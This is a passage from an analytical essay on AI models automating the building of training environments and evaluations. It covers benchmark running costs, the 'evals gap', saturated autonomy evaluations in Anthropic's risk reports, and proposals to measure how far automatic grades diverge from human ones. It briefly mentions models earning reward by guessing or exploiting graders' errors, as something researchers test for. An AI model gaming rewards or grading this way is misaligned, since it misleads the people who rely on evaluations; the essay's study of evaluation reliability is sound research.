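
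#### Whether anyone can check a training environment

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt doubts that building environments for reinforcement learning is an easy-to-verify task. He thinks it isn't very easy to tell whether an environment is reasonable, and he doesn't know how much harm it would do if a large minority were flawed. If building environments is hard to verify, models are improving at it more slowly than at easy-to-verify tasks, and this step would weaken the loop.

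Some parts of building a task are easy to check. In *K2-Horizon*, one agent attempts each theory task from its text alone and reports missing assumptions. Another tries to earn the reward by guessing or by reusing information from the question. These checks can catch a task that is unclear or easy to cheat on, but they don't show whether training on it would teach a model anything useful for other tasks.

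A developer can only learn that by training a model and testing it on something else, which is expensive and may not give a clear answer. The environments in *LegoEnv* rewarded the reference solutions and gave no reward to a model that did nothing, as they should, but training on them produced gains too small to distinguish from chance.

The harm from flawed environments probably depends on whether their flaws have a pattern. Gupta and Joshi found that random grading errors mostly slowed training, while errors that a model could learn to trigger could ruin it. A thousand environments built by one model are more likely to share a flaw than a thousand built by different people. Using several models to build them would help, provided the models don't all make the same mistake.

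### The cost of running long tests

Even if models could build every test for free, somebody would have to run them. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collected the costs of running well-known agent benchmarks:

| What the money buys | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One agent on GAIA, a test of general assistants | Up to $2,829 |
| One agent on MLE-bench, one attempt per competition | $5,500 |
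| One agent on PaperBench, one attempt per paper | $9,500 |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks, run once | $40,000 |
| The same nine models and benchmarks, run eight times | $320,000 |

Some of these estimates use older models, such as OpenAI's o1, so current models may cost more or less. The nine-by-nine comparison comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents under the same conditions.

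Repeated runs are expensive, but evaluators need them to learn how reliable an agent is. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would pass only 1.7% of them all eight times. The agent must therefore be dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which a single run can't reveal.

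According to Hugging Face, evaluators can cut the computing needed for older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but the best reduction for agent benchmarks is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. Some of the spending on agent benchmarks is avoidable. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%. Sharing detailed results would also save other groups from repeating the same runs.

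Cheaper construction helps less as running costs grow. Suppose an evaluation costs $100,000, with $90,000 spent on building it and $10,000 on running it. If models cut the building cost by 90%, the total falls to $19,000, more than half of which is the running cost. If the tasks then become ten times as long and the running cost rises in proportion, the total is $109,000, more than the original cost.

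Long tests also take time that more spending can't reduce, because evaluators can run many attempts in parallel but can't shorten any one of them. The Information reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's Noam Brown expects models to work for weeks or indefinitely. Evaluating a model could then take longer than training it, which would slow development. Better models and better evaluations would feed each other more slowly for the long projects that people most want to forecast.

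### The evals gap

Evaluations also lag behind the need for them. In *The Evals Gap* (2024), Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, described a gap between the evaluations that rigorous safety claims would require and those that exist. Apollo wrote that a good suite could take a small team several months to build, and that running it was often only about a tenth of the total effort. It expected the gap to widen without more investment, because more capable models can do more things, and each takes a more complex test.

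The time it takes to build a test matters more when progress is faster. Suppose a test has room for two more doublings of the best model's time horizon when work on it begins. Anthropic puts the doubling time at about four months, down from seven. At seven months per doubling, the test lasts 14 months from the start of work, so if it takes six months to build, it is useful for eight. At four months per doubling, it is useful for only two. If models cut the building time to one month, it is useful for seven. In that case the loop would help a great deal, even if it never extended to a new kind of work.

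Evaluations have so far not caught up with models. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, wrote in 2025 that existing benchmarks for risk-relevant capabilities were inadequate. Stanford HAI (2026) found that models were taking only months to saturate evaluations that researchers had meant to stay difficult for years.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of its autonomy evaluations were saturated, as METR noted in a review, so the company relied on other evidence, including a staff survey. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

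Anthropic's next report, in August, concluded that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's private data and still couldn't say for certain whether they had.

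Anthropic has also begun tracking the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, and put it at 26% in August. Such a measure doesn't saturate until AI does nearly all of the work. But Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

### What would tell the two cases apart

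It would be most useful to measure how the gap between automatic and human grades changes over several generations of models. METR's study of maintainers found a gap of about 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7, for models that are now out of date. If METR repeated the study with current models and the same precision, the difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 3.8 points. A fall from 24 points to 10 would be clear evidence that models are improving at what the tests leave out, and a rise to 40 would suggest that the skew is growing. A change of less than about 7 points could easily be chance.

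If developers trained models on maintainers' criteria, the gap in open-source software could close while gaps in other fields stayed open. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison in a field where nobody has yet turned the experts' standards into a rubric, and include work that automatic graders reject.

Developers could provide another test with data they already have. Anthropic could ask engineers to regrade a random sample of the open-ended sessions that Claude judged, without telling them which model did the work. If the success rate in the engineers' grades had also risen by about 50 points in six months, the claim about "squishier" capabilities would be much stronger. If it had risen by only 20 points, most of the reported gain would come from Claude's grading.

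Skills that training doesn't target would also be informative. If models trained on generated environments got better at declining unsuitable requests, even though no environment rewarded it, that would support the hopeful case. The drop in *LegoEnv* is early evidence against that case, but it comes from supervised training on two fairly weak models.

Researchers could also track whether newer models build better evaluations. They could ask successive generations of models to build a test for work that only experts can grade, such as legal advice, then use each test to rank held-out models and compare the results with experts' own rankings. If newer models' tests matched the experts' rankings more closely, without the models having seen the experts' judgements, models would be learning to measure something that people hadn't specified for them. If newer models improved only at building coding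 tests, faster test-building would mostly give forecasters more tests of what they can already measure.
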